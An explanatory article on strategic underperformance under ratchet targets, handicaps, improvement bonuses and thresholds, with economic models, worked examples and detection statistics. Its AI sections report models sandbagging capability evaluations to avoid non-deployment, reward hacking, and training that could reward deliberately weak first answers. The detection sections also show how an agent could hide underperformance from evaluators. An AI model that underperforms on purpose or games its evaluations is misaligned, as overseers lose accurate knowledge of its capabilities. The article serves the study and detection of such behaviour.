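# Strategic underperformance: holding back early when later scores depend on earlier ones

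## What it means to hold back for a later score

Strategic underperformance is deliberately scoring below one's ability because a low score now brings an advantage later. It can arise wherever later results are judged against earlier ones. It has occurred in factories that set quotas from past output and in sports that give weaker players a handicap, and it can also occur when developers train artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

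Suppose a worker can make 100 pieces a day. Her target today is 80, and tomorrow's target will be whatever she makes today. Her employer pays her $10 for each day she beats her target. If she always works as hard as she can, she collects $10 on the first day and then faces a target of 100, which she cannot beat. If she instead makes 81 pieces today, 82 tomorrow and so on, she collects the bonus for twenty days, or $200, before she reaches her limit. Over those twenty days, the employer gets 190 fewer pieces than she could have made. His records show her output rising by nearly a quarter, although her ability has not changed.

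Suppose instead that the employer pays $1 for each piece above the target, and the worker will be there for only two days. If she makes 100 pieces today, she earns a $20 bonus today and none tomorrow. If she makes only 80, she gets the $20 tomorrow instead. She gains nothing by waiting, so if she would rather have the money now, she works as fast as she can. A rule that compares results over time can therefore tempt an agent to hold back even when holding back brings no overall gain. Whether the agent gains depends on the size of the later benefit, how long it lasts and how much the agent minds waiting for it.

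The agent is whoever is scored, whether a worker, a competitor, a firm or an AI model. The evaluator is whoever sets the scoring rule and acts on the scores, in this case the employer. The baseline is the earlier result that the evaluator compares with a later one. On the second day of the worker's slow climb, it is 81. Holding back means deliberately scoring below one's ability to gain an advantage later.

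### Low scores with other causes

An output of 81 pieces is, by itself, weak evidence that a worker is holding back for a later score. She may be a novice who cannot make more, or a skilled worker whose machine jammed for an hour. She may also have stopped at 81 because she prefers an easy afternoon, without thinking about tomorrow's target.

Plain slacking is the hardest of these to separate from holding back, since the slacker also could have made more and also chose not to. What separates them is how each would respond if the later gain disappeared. Suppose the employer pays by the piece above the target and promises that today's output will have no effect on tomorrow's target. A worker who was protecting her target now has nothing to protect and speeds up. The slacker already had that pay in front of her and chose the easy afternoon anyway, so the promise changes nothing for her. (The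 comparison needs pay by the piece. Under the flat $10 bonus, 81 pieces earn as much as 100 whether or not the employer makes the promise.)

We can say that an AI model holds back "on purpose" without settling whether it has intentions. The low score only has to occur because of the later advantage. This can happen because the model works out that a low score will serve some goal, or because its training rewarded a pattern of behaviour that includes low early scores.

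### Four kinds of rule that can invite it

- Targets that go up after good results: a factory that far exceeds this year's plan gets a stiffer plan next year.
- Handicaps set from past results: a golfer who plays badly in rounds he does not care about gets extra strokes in the tournament he does care about.
- Improvement scores: a trainee whose bonus depends on her spring test minus her autumn test gains a point for every point she drops in autumn.
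- Thresholds at which a high score brings an unwelcome consequence: a conscript who would rather stay at home fails the fitness test.

Economists call the loss of effort under rising targets the ratchet effect. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) quotes a maxim about Soviet production targets from Bevan and Hood's study of English health care: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105%, but never 125%". Directors got credit for beating the plan by a little, but beating it by a lot would have shown the planners how much the factory could really produce.

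A handicap is an allowance or burden meant to give unequal competitors equal chances. Organisers usually base it on past results, so a player who wants a larger allowance can deliberately play worse. In sport this is usually called sandbagging. A single bad round helps the player less when the organiser counts more rounds, because it moves an average over twenty rounds much less than an average over three.

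To calculate an improvement score, the evaluator subtracts the baseline from the later result. Losing a point on the first test therefore raises the score as much as gaining a point on the second, and is usually far easier.

Under a threshold rule, the evaluator acts on a single score without comparing it to a baseline. Losing points helps the agent only if it keeps the score on the side of the threshold the agent prefers. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper that compares research on scheming AI with the older search for language in apes, describes an example in which experimenters told a model that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model did worse than it did without that warning.

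### Goodhart's law, and why low is easier than high

All of these rules are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop measuring well once rewards depend on it. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks increasingly tried to control inflation by setting targets for the quantity of money in the economy. Money can be counted in several ways (cash alone, or cash plus various kinds of bank deposit), and each country tended to choose the count that had followed national income most steadily until then. By 1975 many of these relationships with income had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the counts the banks had chosen.

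Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers the following year, identifies his *Problems of Monetary Management* as the first appearance of Goodhart's law. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central banking blog, he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis. The best-known version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

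His account also describes how authorities that have set a target often want to show that they met it, so when they notice the other side manipulating the result, they may let it pass in order to claim a success. The worker's employer, who evaluates her, could easily end up in that position. A chart on which output rises every day for a month makes them both look good, so he has little reason to ask how she managed it.

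As Goodhart first put it, the law gives no amounts, and it leaves open whether people will push a measure up or down. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, supply both in a small mathematical model. A statistician publishes a formula that predicts an outcome from facts about each person, as a lender might predict from an applicant's records how well she will repay. People then alter those facts, at some cost to themselves, in order to get a better prediction. If the cost rises with the square of the alteration, the best alteration for the person is

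a = β / c

where β is the weight that the formula gives to the fact and c sets how steeply the cost rises. Doubling the weight doubles the distortion, and so does halving c. If the weight is negative, a is negative too, and people push the number down.

A baseline has this kind of negative weight, because a higher first score makes the later gain look smaller. Hennessy and Goodhart assume that raising a number is as hard as lowering it by the same amount, but on tests of ability, lowering a score is much easier. The worker cannot make 120 pieces however hard she tries, but she can make 50 by going home at noon. A pupil has to know the answers to get a high mark but can get a low one by leaving half of them blank. In the formula, c is therefore small for lowering a score and very large for raising it, so agents will tend to move an early score further when they want it low than when they want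 it high.

Pushing a score up can take effort even when the agent cheats. Thomas and Uminsky describe how hospitals responded when the English health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency room, and some made patients wait outside in queues of ambulances. According to the official figures, staff saw 90% of patients within four hours, but in a survey only 69% of patients said they were seen that quickly. An agent can score low without any such arrangements, and a deliberate low score is harder to detect because honest agents sometimes do badly too.

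But an agent who holds back gives up any reward for a good early score, which for a salesman on commission may be most of his income. The agent also has to stay believable, since a champion who suddenly plays like a beginner raises suspicion. Both drawbacks are small when the early test carries no reward and the evaluator has never seen the agent perform, as is true of many first tests.

### When the agent is an AI model

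A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, one small piece at a time, by estimating which piece should come next. Its behaviour depends on a very large collection of internal numbers, which developers set by training the model rather than by hand. The training procedure tries the model on examples, measures how far its output falls short, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the shortfall, and repeats this many times. Thomas and Uminsky point out that the measure is the target by definition in such a process, so they think Goodhart's law matters even more for AI.

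Training usually begins with a large body of text, and later stages shape how the model uses what it learned. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that improvements in AI systems increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training. One of the main techniques is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, several times. A grader, which may be a person, another model or a simple check against the right answer, gives each attempt a number called the reward. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what earned high rewards and less likely to repeat what earned low ones.

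The reward in this procedure may not match what the developers intended. Training strengthens any trick that earns a high reward, and researchers call this reward hacking. Thomas and Uminsky describe a re-creation of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The re-creation learned to pass forever when it was allowed to pass.

Suppose a developer wants a model that corrects its own mistakes, and so rewards improvement, measured as the gain in marks from its first answer to its second. If the first answer deserves 9 marks out of 10, the model can gain at most 1, whereas it can gain up to 8 if the first answer deserves 2. Training on that reward can therefore strengthen whatever led the model to write the bad first answer, even if the model has no plan to hold back.

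A model's score also has consequences in capability evaluations, which test what an AI model can do. Developers often use the results to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, observe that tests for dangerous capabilities are widely used to trigger safety plans. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing beforehand could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. An evaluation used this way is a threshold rule that imposes restrictions on models scoring above the line. The rule gives a model a motive to score low only if the restrictions would hinder one of its goals and it has some idea of where the line is.

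AI researchers use the word "sandbagging" more broadly than golfers do. For Taylor and colleagues it means that a model conceals its true capabilities, and their definition mentions neither a later score nor any gain to the model. They allow that a malicious developer might train a model to fail safety tests, which would benefit the developer, or that a developer might cause the concealment by accident, for instance by botching an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge, which would benefit nobody. *Lessons from a Chimp* uses a definition closer to the sporting one, in which models understate their abilities where doing so may be in their interests. Yet one of its examples is a model that experimenters had instructed to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might give away dangerous information. The model complied, though no later reward was at stake, and it readily gave the right answers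 under other instructions.

The model that faced the 50% limit is a borderline case. Its experimenters had given it the goal of advancing mathematical research, and staying in use would serve that goal, so holding back could bring a later benefit. But that benefit was deployment, and no later score depended on the earlier one. An employer or a golf club can change how a baseline enters a later comparison, but here the evaluator has no baseline to change. The evaluator has to find out what the model can really do or change what follows from a high score.

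## Working out whether a scoring rule pays for holding back

A scoring rule rewards holding back if one extra early point leaves the agent worse off overall. The way to check is to list everything the point changes for the agent, now and later, and add up the effects. The list should cover whatever the agent cares about, which is often more than money. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) mention the zealous typist who soon has more work than she can handle in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, a mathematical study of central planning. The typist's extra work belongs on the list even if her pay stays the same.

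Some entries will be gains, such as the better offers a good early score may bring the agent if rival employers can see it. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) compare their own model, in which an agent may try to look incapable, with one by Bengt Holmström in which the agent tries to look capable. One difference is that Holmström's agent works in a competitive market, where good past results raise his pay.

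For a real rule, take the sales goals at CCU, the largest producer of beverages in Chile. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, give the formula that the company uses for each salesperson and type of product:

goal = 0.25 × last month's sales + 0.15 × sales two months ago + 0.10 × sales three months ago + 0.50 × sales twelve months ago

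An extra case sold this March raises the goal by 0.25 cases in April, 0.15 in May, 0.10 in June and 0.50 next March, for a total of one case. If the company paid a flat $1 for each case above the goal, a salesman would gain $1 in March and lose $1 over the following year, so his only benefit would be getting the money sooner. If he values a dollar next month at 99 cents today, that benefit is worth about 6.5 cents.

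CCU's actual commission starts at roughly 75% of the goal and stops rising at 125%. A salesman who has already reached 125% earns no commission on an extra case, but the case still raises his later goals, so selling it loses him money overall. A colleague at 100% of his goal may still make a small net gain from an extra case.

### A test for two scores

Many improvement bonuses depend on only two scores. The agent's pay, counted in today's money, is then

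pay = w1·s1 + d·w2·(s2 − k·s1)

Here s1 and s2 are the early and the later score, w1 is what the agent earns for each early point, and w2 is what the agent earns for each point of improvement. The number k is the share of the early score that the evaluator subtracts. The discount factor d is how much the agent values a gain one period later, as a fraction of the same gain now. An extra early point adds w1 and takes away d·k·w2, so holding back pays when

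d·k·w2 > w1

Suppose a trainee can score 60 in autumn and 80 in spring, and her d is 0.9. Her employer pays $2 for each autumn point and $5 for each point of improvement, and he subtracts the whole autumn score, so k is 1. Each point she gives up in autumn loses her $2 but adds d·k·w2, or $4.50, to the value of her improvement, a net gain of $2.50. If she does her best both times, the autumn test is worth $120 to her and the improvement $90, for a total of $210. If she gives up 20 points in autumn, the amounts are $80 and $180, for a total of $260. Because the gain per point never shrinks, her best choice would be to score zero in autumn if she expected people to believe that score.

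Now suppose the employer subtracts only 40% of the autumn score. With k at 0.4, d·k·w2 falls to $1.80, just below $2. She earns $372 if she does her best in autumn and $368 if she throws away 20 points. The employer can avoid paying her more overall by taking a fixed $162 off her pay whatever she scores, which doesn't change the $4 difference. The drawback is that most of her bonus now depends on how well she does in spring, and much less of it on how far she has come since autumn.

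For the worker paid by the piece for two days, w1 and w2 were both $1 and k was 1, so holding back would have paid only if d were above 1. Her flat $10 bonus needs a different calculation, because one more piece often doesn't affect whether she gets it. With flat prizes and thresholds, comparing the agent's whole plans is safer than counting single points.

So far, the only downside of a high score for the trainee has been a smaller later bonus. If she also has to study for it, a positive total may still be too small to make her try. In the second version, she keeps only 20 cents from each autumn point, which is enough to stop her spoiling answers she knows but probably not enough to make her give up a weekend to study. An agent has a reason to spoil its own score when the total is negative, but when the total is positive and small, it just has little reason to work. The ratchet effect in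 workplaces often takes this second, milder form.

Past results can also count in the agent's favour. *Performance Cycles* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2023) studies an agent whose reward depends on the sum of its current and previous output. More output now always raises the later reward, so the agent has no reason to hold back, but its output still swings up and down. Each further unit adds less to the reward than the one before, so the agent eases off after a good period, when it has less to gain from effort, and works harder after a weak one. The swings shrink as output approaches a steady level. An evaluator who sees a poor result straight after a good one should therefore check whether extra output raises or lowers the agent's total reward across periods before suspecting that the rule punishes success.

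### Targets that keep moving

When targets change every period, one good result can raise all the later ones. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled a firm that has to weigh a higher reward today against more ambitious targets later. Suppose the firm earns b for each unit above its target, and the planner then moves the target by a fraction L of the overshoot:

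next target = target + L × (output − target)

An extra unit today earns b and raises the next target by L. If the firm's later output does not change, the target after that is higher by L(1 − L), the following one by L(1 − L)², and so on. These increases shrink but add up to one whole unit, just as at CCU. With an interest rate of r per period, the firm divides a loss one period away by 1 + r, a loss two periods away by (1 + r)², and so on. The later losses are then worth

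b·L/(1 + r) + b·L(1 − L)/(1 + r)² + … = b·L/(r + L)

Subtracting this from b gives the value of the extra unit to a firm that looks ahead:

b − b·L/(r + L) = b·r/(r + L)

With r at 0.1 and L at 0.5, the net reward for an extra unit is one sixth of b. If the bonus is $6 a unit, the firm earns $6 now for an extra unit but loses, in today's money, $2.73 next period, $1.24 the period after, and 56 cents the period after that. The losses over all later periods add up to $5, so the firm will work about as hard as one that earns $1 a unit and has a fixed target.

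The firm keeps more of the bonus when the revision is smaller. At the same interest rate, it keeps half of b if L is 0.1 but only one eleventh if L is 1. How often the planner revises also matters, because r is the interest for one period. If the planner keeps L at 0.5 but revises every month instead of every year, an annual interest rate of 10% becomes about 0.8% a month, and the $6 bonus is worth only 9 cents to the firm. An agent who will soon leave loses less. In the last period before the firm closes, an extra unit is worth the full $6, and in the period before that it is worth $3.27.

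When r is above zero, b·r/(r + L) is positive, so a steady bonus with this kind of target weakens effort but doesn't make it profitable to throw output away. That changes if the bonus rate is due to rise or if the bonus has a cap like CCU's.

The formula also assumes that a higher target is a harder one. *The Ratchet Effect*, which draws on nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that targets rose after good performance but their perceived difficulty fell. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much harder the next target will be, as well as how much higher.

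### When the evaluator is guessing at ability

Weitzman's planner follows a known formula. Freixas and colleagues object that real planners mostly do not commit to one. A planner looks at what a firm has produced, works out what it can probably do, and then sets whatever terms suit the planner best. The firm therefore has a reason to look weak, and producing little is a good way to do so. Weitzman had already noted, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, that managers on ordinary piecework terms will try to persuade their superiors that output is likely to be small.

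A small example, with the kind of cost function Freixas and colleagues use, shows how strong the motive can be. A planner pays a firm $1 for each unit it makes above a quota, but cannot tell whether the firm is weak or able. Producing y units costs a weak firm y²/160 dollars and an able firm y²/200 dollars, so a weak firm earns the most by making 80 units and an able firm by making 100. The planner sets the quota at 40, the highest a weak firm can accept without making a loss.

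| Firm and behaviour | Quota | Output | Pay | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak firm | 40 | 80 | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| Able firm, working normally | 40 | 100 | $60 | $50 | $10 |
| Able firm, posing as weak | 40 | 80 | $40 | $32 | $8 |
| Able firm, after the planner finds out | 50 | 100 | $50 | $50 | $0 |

Suppose there are two years. If the able firm makes 100 units in the first year, the planner sees what it can do, raises the quota to 50 and takes away its profit in the second. If the firm makes 80, the quota stays at 40, and the firm can safely make 100 units in the second year and earn $10. Holding back costs the firm $2 in the first year and earns it $10 in the second, so it pays whenever d is above 0.2.

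In the full model the planner can also change the price per unit, but the firm still compares the cost of posing as weak with the later gain. If the gain is clearly larger, every able firm poses, and the planner learns nothing from the first year. If the cost is clearly larger, every able firm shows what it can do. If neither is clearly larger, able firms pose some of the time, so low output suggests that a firm is weak but doesn't prove it.

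A planner can make posing more expensive by paying more per unit early on. In the example, the cost of posing rises with the square of the price, so at $2 a unit it is $8. For a firm with d at 0.9, the price would have to exceed about $2.12, more than double the original, to make posing unprofitable. Freixas and colleagues also find cases in which the planner does best by setting first-year terms so harsh that a weak firm produces nothing, even though the planner would want both kinds of firm to produce if there were only one year. An able firm posing as weak would then have to shut down too.

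With many levels of ability the problem gets worse, because a firm can pose as one only slightly weaker than itself. If the able firm in the example imitates a firm that would make 98 units, it loses 2 cents this year and gains $1 next year. The gain is fifty times the loss, compared with five times when it imitates the firm that makes 80. Laffont and Tirole prove that when a regulated firm's ability can lie anywhere within a range, no first-period reward scheme can get firms of every ability to reveal themselves without a promise about the second period. Very generous early rewards do not solve the problem, because a weaker firm can strain to match a better one for a year, collect the reward and quit before the tougher terms arrive.

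Laffont and Tirole find that if the possible abilities are close together and the regulator uses only simple schemes, the regulator does best to set every firm the same cost target. In one case they work out, average effort in the first period is as high as it would be under the best one-period contract. However, the able firms meet the target with little effort while the weaker ones have to work hard, so the regulator doesn't find out which firms are able.

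### Why a promise helps, and why evaluators break it

The motive to pose disappears if the planner binds itself to ignore what it learns. Suppose the planner in the example fixes the quota at 40 for both years. The able firm then makes 100 units and earns $10 each year, and posing would lose it $2. In the first year the planner pays $20 more than it would pay a posing firm and gets 20 more units. If a unit is worth more than $1 to the planner, both sides are better off. Laffont and Tirole write that commitment "eliminates dynamics and ratcheting" in their model, where a regulator that can commit itself does best to offer the same terms twice.

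At the start of the second year, the planner has a reason to break its promise. It has seen the firm make 100 units and has already benefited from the firm's honesty. If the planner raises the quota to 50 after all, it saves $10, and the firm will still make 100 units because that is still its best choice. A firm that expects this will hold back from the beginning, so the promise works only if the evaluator would find it hard to break or would lose by breaking it.

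Freixas and colleagues give several reasons why planners rarely make such promises. A planner is free to change its schemes, and a successor may feel no duty to honour them. Drawing up long-term terms for a great many firms is expensive. The planner may also learn something new from another source, and the terms would have to allow for every such discovery. The last reason is hard to dismiss, since an evaluator who has promised never to revise a target must keep it even when new machinery makes it very easy to meet.

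An employer can make a partial promise. CCU wrote its goal formula into its labour contracts, so its salespeople know how much a good month will raise their later goals, although it still raises them. Competition between employers or workers may also reduce holding back. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects in an experiment without competition, but these nearly disappeared when they introduced it.

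### An agent as patient as the evaluator

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) shows that whether an evaluator can solve the problem by learning over hundreds of rounds instead of two depends heavily on the agent's patience. The paper studies a website that repeatedly sells advertising space to the same buyer. In each round the seller names a price, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The seller doesn't know what the space is worth to the buyer and tries to learn it from her answers. Accepting a high price is like scoring well on an early test, because the seller learns that the buyer can pay more.

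Suppose each space is worth $1 to the buyer, and she refuses every price above 5 cents. Higher prices bring in nothing, so an ordinary learning algorithm will settle below 5 cents. A better algorithm of this kind will just reach that price sooner. By the usual measure it has done well, because 5 cents was the best price to charge someone who behaved like that.

Amin and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure, which compares the seller's revenue with what he would have earned by charging an honest buyer the best fixed price. They measure the buyer's patience by adding up her discount factors over all the rounds, 1 + d + d² and so on, and call the sum her horizon. They prove that if no space is worth more than $1, then for any pricing algorithm there is some buyer who costs the seller at least one twelfth of her horizon.

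If the buyer does not discount, she is as patient as the seller in this model, and her horizon is the number of rounds. The seller can then lose at least $100 over 1,200 rounds and at least $200 over 2,400, so the average loss per round does not shrink as the seller gains experience. If the buyer's d is 0.9, her horizon never exceeds 10, and the guaranteed loss stays below 84 cents however long they trade. The guaranteed loss is only a lower limit, and a badly designed algorithm can lose much more.

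The seller can still find out what the buyer would pay. If he sets prices at random, regardless of her answers, she has no reason to lie, and he soon has a good estimate. But once he uses such answers to set her prices, a patient buyer has a reason to lie. The planner had the same problem with its quota, and more data does not solve it.

A seller can learn what to charge a less patient buyer. One algorithm that Amin and colleagues propose tries each price many times and then charges the most profitable one for a long stretch. The buyer's answers during that stretch do not affect later prices, so she answers honestly. She could still lie during the trial, but she would have to go without advertising space she wants, round after round, to get lower prices much later. A long trial makes the seller's estimate more precise, and it also means the buyer has to give up more to lie. An evaluator can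 apply this by making a first test long and attaching a large loss to failing it, provided the agent cares enough about what it loses in the meantime.

### When neither side knows how hard the job is

The models of hidden ability assume the agent knows from the start what it can do. Often nobody knows yet, as when a factory installs a new machine and has to find out how much a worker can make on it. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar, 2014) analyses this case. The employer and the worker start with the same beliefs about how hard the job is, and both learn from the output, but only the worker knows how much effort he put in.

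That gives him a reason to ease off. If he works a little less than the employer expects, output will tend to be lower, and she will tend to conclude that the job is hard. Next year she offers better terms to keep him. He knows the job is easier than she thinks, because some of the shortfall was his own doing, so those terms leave him with a profit.

A steeper first-year bonus, the obvious remedy, creates a new problem because the worker can always quit. If he works harder than the employer expects, she may decide that the job is easy and offer him poor terms the next year. He can then leave and lose nothing, because she was already going to make him no better off than he would be elsewhere.

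Suppose that, at the effort the employer wants, the worker would need $5 to make up for the trouble of a little extra effort, and easing off by the same amount would bring him $3 in better terms next year. The bonus for that bit of effort must be at least $8 to stop him easing off and at most $5 to stop him overdoing it, so no bonus can do both. The same problem arises at every level of effort between the lowest and the highest, so in Bhaskar's model the employer cannot get the worker to choose moderate effort in the first year.

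The result depends on the worker being exactly indifferent between staying and leaving, which few real employers could arrange. It is better evidence that a steeper bonus may fail to stop workers holding back than that moderate effort is impossible in practice. Bhaskar shows that the clash can disappear if both sides commit to a long contract that binds the worker to stay. It can also disappear if the worker's outside prospects vary in ways the employer cannot see, because poorer terms then make him gradually more likely to leave. If a floor under his pay leaves him better off than he would be elsewhere, the prospect of later terms can sometimes make him work harder in the first year.

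### A checklist for a scoring rule

- What is the sign of the early score's total effect? Add up the gains and losses from one extra point, including workload and outside offers. If the rule has a cap or a threshold, repeat the sum at several scores, because the sign may change.
- How patient is the agent? Ask how long it expects to stay and how soon the later reward arrives. Someone who leaves next month has little reason to protect next year's target. Impatience may offer no protection at all with an AI model, since developers can train it on a single reward for two answers together, which amounts to setting d at 1.
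- Does the agent know the rule? An agent that has not noticed the link between early and later scores will not plan around it. Bojilov and colleagues found that experienced salespeople responded at once when their goal-setting rule changed, whatever their education. They also cite work by Abeler, Huffman and Raymond in which such rules put a considerable strain on workers' reasoning. Newcomers may therefore take time to catch on. An AI model shaped by training need not know the rule at all.
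- What does scoring low cost? Count lost pay, the risk of dismissal and the chance that nobody will believe the score. On a first test that carries no reward, w1 is zero. Unless something else makes a low score costly, any weight on the baseline is then enough to make holding back pay.

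## Telling a held-back score from chance or lack of ability

A trainee who scores 60 in autumn and 80 in spring may have learned a great deal in between. She may also have slept badly before the first test, had an easier paper the second time, or deliberately lost 20 points on the first test to collect a bigger bonus for improving. The two scores would be the same in each case, so an evaluator who suspects her of holding back needs other evidence.

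### Four ways an improvement score can mislead

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways a measure can fail into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. Each can produce a large improvement score even when someone has learned little.

The regressional variant comes from luck. Luck affects every score, so an evaluator who selects for high scores also selects for good luck. Luck affects an improvement score twice, because bad luck in autumn raises it and so does good luck in spring. The trainees whose scores improved most will tend to have had both.

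In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds for ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. A gain of 5 points may usually mean that a trainee has learned something, but a gain of 50 may well mean that she missed half the autumn paper. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. A test can fail in the same way at the top of its scale, since a trainee who gets 98 out of 100 in autumn can study all winter and raise her score by at most 2 points.

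The causal variant results from the evaluator's own actions. If an employer coaches all his trainees in exam technique between the two tests, their scores will rise even if they are no better at the job.

In the adversarial variant, an agent whose goals differ from the evaluator's causes the failure. Holding back in autumn and copying answers in spring are both examples. When the evaluator's reward gives the agent the motive, Manheim and Garrabrant call the failure a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to claim the money. An improvement bonus can have the same effect, because a trainee may have had no reason to fail the autumn test until her employer offered the bonus.

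These causes of a low score often occur together. A trainee may drop 10 points on purpose and lose another 6 through bad luck, but her employer sees only the total.

### Improvement that nobody earned

An evaluator can calculate how much improvement to expect from luck. Suppose ability in a group averages 70 with a standard deviation of 8, which means that about two thirds of people are within 8 points of the average. Luck on the day adds an error with a standard deviation of 6. The squares of the two add up, 64 + 36 = 100, so the scores have a standard deviation of 10. Ability accounts for 64 parts in 100 of the variation, and if nobody learns anything between the tests,

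expected next score = 70 + 0.64 × (first score − 70)

People who scored 60 will average 63.6 next time, a gain of 3.6 points without any change in ability or effort. People who scored 80 will lose 3.6 points on average. A score of 60 can come from someone with an ability of 66 who had bad luck or from someone with an ability of 54 who had equally good luck. Bad luck is more likely because more people have an ability of 66 than of 54.

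Statisticians call this regression to the mean. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, it occurs whenever two paired measures are not perfectly correlated. If the employer sends everyone who scored below 60 to a course that teaches them nothing, their scores will still rise by about 5.5 points on average. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that people can easily mistake such a gain for a programme's effect when they have no equivalent comparison group.

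The 3.6 points are only an average. About one in five honest people who score 60 will score 70 or more the next time, and about 16 in 1,000 will score 80 or more. It is therefore very hard to tell from two scores alone whether a trainee who went from 60 to 70 held back the first time or was unlucky. Handicap committees in golf, which also have to judge sudden improvements, use statistics for the same reason.

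*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, describes the regressional variant as the easiest to beat because Bayes' rule corrects for it. The formula above is one such correction. The paper describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply once a measure leaves its usual range.

The correction depends on choosing the right group. *Scientific Misunderstanding* objects to explanations that treat regression as a cause, and points out that the expected change depends on the group a person is assigned to. If the trainee who scored 60 works in a branch where ability averages 55, with the same spread, her expected next score is 58.2, a small fall instead of a gain. The evaluator should choose the group before he sees her second score. Otherwise, he could pick a group that makes almost any gain look suspicious or innocent.

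The correction also assumes that very large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, choosing high scores does little harm. But if huge errors are common enough compared with real differences in the goal, then among the highest scores, a higher score goes with a worse result on the goal. On a test where computers sometimes crash, the trainees whose scores rose most may have learned less than those whose scores rose moderately.

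More testing reduces the problem. If the employer averages two autumn tests and gets 60, he expects 62.2 next time, so the unearned gain falls from 3.6 points to 2.2.

### Comparing agents who gain from a low score with those who don't

Comparing agents who gain from a low score with agents who don't can help distinguish holding back from bad luck, which affects both groups. Suppose that before the autumn test, an employer randomly promises half of 200 trainees an improvement bonus and the other half fixed pay. If the bonus group averages 64 and the fixed-pay group averages 70, luck is a poor explanation. When individual scores have a standard deviation of about 10 points, the gap between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points.

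This is the best general test of whether a rule lowers early scores, but it cannot identify which trainees held back. Some of the gap may come from honest trainees who revised less because the bonus made a good autumn score worth less to them. If the employer compares two existing branches instead of drawing lots, a branch with honest trainees can fail the test because it hired weaker people that year.

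A few agents who hold back are easy to miss in a large group. If 5 of the 100 trainees with the bonus each deliberately lose 20 points, the group's average falls by only one point, which the employer would attribute to luck.

### Scores just under a limit

When a rule has a threshold, the evaluator can count the scores just on either side of it. Suppose anyone who scores 60 or less gets six weeks of extra training on full pay, which many trainees would want. If everyone in a group of 1,000 with the same spread of scores as before tried their best, about 24 should score exactly 60 and about 27 exactly 61. If 45 people score 60 and only 6 score 61, about 21 of them probably lowered their score by a point to get the extra training.

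The count shows that something is increasing the number of scores at the limit, and by roughly how much. But about 24 of the 45 trainees would have scored 60 anyway, so an employer who accused all 45 of holding back would be wrong more than half the time. The trainees may not be responsible for the extra 60s at all, since a kind marker could have taken a point off people who had 61 and seemed to need the training.

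The test depends on scores clustering just under the limit. A careful agent avoids this by aiming for 53 instead of 60, and agents who don't know where the limit is won't cluster there either. The test also doesn't help with a plain improvement score, because every lost point is worth the same and there is no limit to stay under.

### Easy questions wrong, hard ones right

The pattern of an agent's mistakes can reveal more than their number. In *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) describe a study by Frederick and Foster that used 100 questions about abstract figures. People with real cognitive impairments could answer the easiest questions, while even healthy people had to guess on the hardest. Honest people did gradually worse as the questions got harder. People who faked an impairment scored below chance on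 the easy questions and closer to chance on the hard ones, presumably because they could avoid a right answer only when they knew it.

Fakers can also misjudge what should be difficult. Orthey and colleagues describe a patient whom Hiscock and Hiscock suspected of faking. He had to remember a five-digit number for 5, 10 or 15 seconds and then pick it out from two choices. A five-year-old scored above chance at all three delays. The patient scored at chance after 5 seconds and below chance after 10 and 15, apparently because he thought a longer wait should make him worse.

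Validity checks in concussion tests also flag results that are implausible even for someone with a real injury. But an odd pattern does not prove bad faith. A self-taught bookkeeper who handles difficult accounts every week may miss easy questions about textbook terms they never learned.

An agent who knows which questions are hard can avoid the odd pattern. A trainee who can score 80 only has to miss the 20 hardest questions she can answer, and her paper will look much like that of someone whose ability is 60. This is especially easy if the questions are in order of difficulty.

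### Scores worse than guessing

Someone who knows nothing should still get about 25 right out of 100 questions with four options each. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, apply the standard formula for guessing to hearing tests. The chance of getting exactly k answers right out of n is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

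where p is the chance of guessing one answer correctly, here 0.25. Adding up the chances of every result from 0 to 15 gives 0.011, so about 11 in 1,000 honest guessers will get 15 or fewer right. Only about one in 7,300 will get 10 or fewer. An agent with such a low score probably recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

The probability used to judge a low score should include the chances of all lower scores. Steffens and colleagues treat a low result as suspicious when the chance of getting exactly that number is 5% or less. On this test, their rule would flag a score of 20, although nearly 15% of honest guessers score 20 or lower.

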